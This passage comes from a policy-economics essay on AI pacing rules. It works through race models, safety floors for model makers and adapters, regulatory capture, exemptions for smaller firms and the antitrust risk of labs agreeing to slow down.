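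A treaty would solve the problem more directly, but hardly anyone expects a strong one soon. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei proposes starting with narrow bans on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and leaves limits on speed for later.

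Open-weight models are harder to cover. A law can make a developer test a model before publishing it, and can forbid American cloud companies to host one that failed, but it can't do much about copies already on people's own computers. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, and perhaps far more serious biological and nuclear ones. But if customers prefer the newest closed models, an older open one may take little business from a regulated lab while still helping an attacker.

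A rival may also be covered by the law and break it. In the game, a lab that secretly chooses low safety while its rival obeys earns 56 instead of 45. The law deters it only if

chance of detection × penalty > 11

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 22. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 110, more than twice what an honest lab earns. California's million-dollar fines look tiny by this standard. The power to block a release is more useful, because a month's delay could cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars.

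Karpf (2026) makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei's embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab can report a violation but can't fine anyone. That was a good objection to the September plan, but it applies less to Amodei's November principles, under which the government could stop both releases and internal training.

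### Three labs in a race

A lab in the two-lab game can choose only high or low safety, whereas each of the three labs in Gan's model chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research on the way from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. It tries to maximize

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, where H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs. The second discounts later profits, where T is the number of months the lab takes and r is a monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. In the brackets, Π is a commercial prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab keeps whoever wins. A lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times a given rival's odds of winning.

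Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to lower H before a lab accepted it. For N racing labs, the answer is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule it is r, or 0.25 percent. One of the labs wins the prize in either case, so when they all slow down together, the industry loses only from the delay. The labs also have to count all of the danger, while a racing lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds.

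The difference is enormous in the results:

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| One lab nearly stops | 35 percent at the other two | Differs by lab | 57 percent |
| Common rule, delay of up to 12 months | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Common rule, any delay allowed | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

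If only one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the reduction in risk is about 27 percent of what it would be if all three did. It is this large because the other two also slow down somewhat. But Gan's formulas imply that the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty.

The 69-month rule is close to a halt in capability research, and none of the three companies has proposed anything like it. The 12-month version is closer to Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" and achieves about 40 percent of the reduction in risk.

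Gan also applies the model to the White House accord. The accord's audits alone don't slow the labs, since each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs would then raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

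That response is exaggerated. If 25 percent of compute goes to safety and 75 percent to research, nothing is left for customers. A real company wouldn't switch off its products to win a race, but the labs in Gan's model lose nothing by doing so because they earn nothing from customers during the period. If the model included customer revenue, the labs would probably speed up less. Even without it, the risk falls by 21 percentage points, so the audits are worth having although they don't slow the race.

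Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 points rather than 69. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, his method can't reproduce the assumed race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who are the main reason to doubt that a rule would apply to every lab. The model supports the second step of the argument for labs that a rule does bind, but the 69 months is not a forecast.

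### A minimum that lowers safety

A common rule also has to cover the right companies. Laufer and colleagues model two that work on the same product. One makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the maker, the adapter, both or neither.
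2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The maker builds the model and brings it to a safety level b₀.
4. The adapter raises this to a final level b₁, or leaves it alone.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

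maker's profit = d × R × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

adapter's profit = (1 − d) × R × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

R is the revenue for each unit of safety, and d is the maker's share of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 4, c₀ and c₁ are both 1, and the companies always split the revenue equally. The formulas then give these results:

| Floor for the maker | Floor for the adapter | Safety added by the maker | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
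|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| None | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A safety floor of 1.6 that applies only to the adapter lowers the product's safety from 2.0 to 1.6. The maker knows the adapter must reach 1.6 by law, so it stops its own safety work and leaves the adapter to pay for all of it. The maker loses 0.8 in revenue but saves 1 in costs. At a floor of 1.4, it would lose 1.2 in revenue to save the same 1, so it continues its safety work. In this example, any adapter-only floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and one somewhat above 2 raises it.

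The last row supports the level-playing-field argument. When both companies have floors, the product is safer and both earn more. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so without a rule each does too little. The law lets each rely on the other to do more.

In the full model, the companies negotiate the split after they learn the rules, so the adapter could demand a larger share in compensation. Laufer and colleagues still find that a weak floor that applies only to adapters backfires in a wide range of settings. California's and New York's frontier laws avoid this mistake because they apply to model makers. A law like Colorado's, which mainly burdens the organizations that use AI, comes closer to it.

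The maker in this model has no competitors, and its customers notice safety and pay for it. The model therefore applies better to medical chatbots that give bad advice than to labs that race one another and risk rare catastrophes.

### Who benefits from the rule

A company can support a common rule because it will burden competitors more than itself, a strategy that economists call raising rivals' costs. The two-lab game shows how this affects support. Suppose there is also a probability v that the rule will bind only the rival, in which case Lab A earns 56. Its condition for supporting the rule becomes

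45 − 14q + 11v > 42

If v is 0.2, Lab A should support the rule as long as q is below 0.37. Lab A gains 14 if the rule is certain to bind only its rival, compared with 3 if the rule binds both labs. A lab's support for a rule therefore doesn't show that it wants a level playing field, since it would have more reason to support a rule that bound only its rival.

Anthropic is open to the suspicion that the rules it supports would favor it, because it already does much of what it wants the law to require, such as admitting evaluators and waiting 14 days. Its rivals would have to make larger changes. A limit on the industry's pace could also protect whichever company is ahead, because those behind could no longer catch up by moving faster.

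But a sincere lab would also adopt a practice before asking lawmakers to require it of everyone. The lab's motive matters less than the rule's effects. If a rule requires useful tests, it ought to cost more for labs that have been skipping them. A rule is worrying if it costs rivals a lot and prevents little harm, such as one that requires a particular company's method when a cheaper one works equally well.

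Capture is easier when the companies help to write the tests. Hassabis would have the industry pay for his standards body, and the labs would advise on its first tests. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on its board, and he wants the body to develop its own secret tests eventually. These precautions are sensible but may not be enough if most of the qualified experts have worked for the labs or hope to. Giving officials more power creates the opposite danger, that they will punish companies they dislike. To prevent this, Anthropic would limit the power to block a release to the four named dangers and require safeguards against political favoritism.

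Fixed costs can also keep new companies out, and the usual response is to set a size threshold. Hassabis would exempt any model that isn't at the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Lawfare notes that Amodei also repeatedly stresses the need to spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier.

These exemptions conflict with a level playing field, because every exempt company is a rival that the rule doesn't bind. If exempt companies provide 10 percent of a lab's competition, the lab's expected profit under the rule falls from 45 to 43.6 and it should still support the rule, but at 25 percent it should no longer support it. A threshold based on computing power may also exempt a company that builds an equally dangerous model by training more efficiently. Hassabis would instead classify models by their scores on regularly updated tests, which would cover an efficient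 newcomer as soon as its model became powerful enough to matter. That seems better, although a company can calculate its computing power in advance and may not know its test scores until it has paid for the training.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A common rule might raise safety spending at the careless labs while lowering it at the careful ones. Suppose three labs of equal size spend 2, 4 and 9 percent of their compute on safety, an average of 5 percent. A law then requires at least 4 percent. If the third lab stays at 9 percent, the average rises to 5.7 percent. If it cuts back to the legal minimum, the average falls to 4 percent. The law increases total safety spending only if the third lab stays above 7 percent.

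Whether the careful lab cuts back depends on why it spent more. If it wanted to prevent a law, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model, that reason disappears once the law passes, but it still has reason to spend more if it wanted to attract customers and staff. Amodei believes competition for staff is strong. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work.

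The average can also be misleading. If one careless lab can cause a catastrophe, raising the lowest share from 2 to 4 percent may be worth a cut in the highest share. But if other labs copy the careful lab's discoveries, a cut at that lab also hurts safety at the others.

A federal law could set a more literal maximum. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules much like those in California, New York and Illinois. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan would also override state laws on the same risks. Labs would then have one set of duties, but no state could require more if the federal rules proved too weak. Regular updates would reduce this problem. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months at first, much more often than Congress usually amends a statute.

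### Agreeing without a law

Labs could try to create a common rule themselves by agreeing to slow down or meet the same standards, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could violate it. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

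Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that competitors can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A lab that defended a joint slowdown by saying the race is unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

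Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment, an arrangement the companies had presented as cooperation on a public problem. AI labs could make a similar agreement about safety work, for example that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

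Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Gan notes that courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", meaning they weigh an agreement's effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. Agreeing on how to test AI models for biological weapons risks is therefore safer than agreeing on release dates. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would restrict competition, because the Constitution protects petitions to the government.

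Amodei wants the government to give labs a waiver for coordination that the law may otherwise forbid. Huamani and Chan report that Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before working on safety. Cohere's Gomez opposed the waiver, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". Altman is right that a lab can spend more on its own safety work without anyone's permission. But a lab that would hold back a model for three months only if its rivals did the same needs a lawful way to get their agreement.

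On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The case may well fail, since the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough to support such a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. But even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing delays with rivals. Competition law can perhaps reduce safety investment more directly than any other law a frontier lab might fear, because it can penalize labs for coordinating on safety precautions.

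A statute would avoid most of this risk, because a lab that obeys a legal limit hasn't conspired with anyone. Congress would still have to decide what to limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice or how to enforce it. A limit on training compute, a waiting period before a model may help build its successor and a mandatory pause after a failed test would impose very different costs on each lab. Until a bill specifies one, executives can't estimate the cost of complying or the chance that a rival will avoid the rule. They could support pacing in general and still oppose the first bill that defines it.
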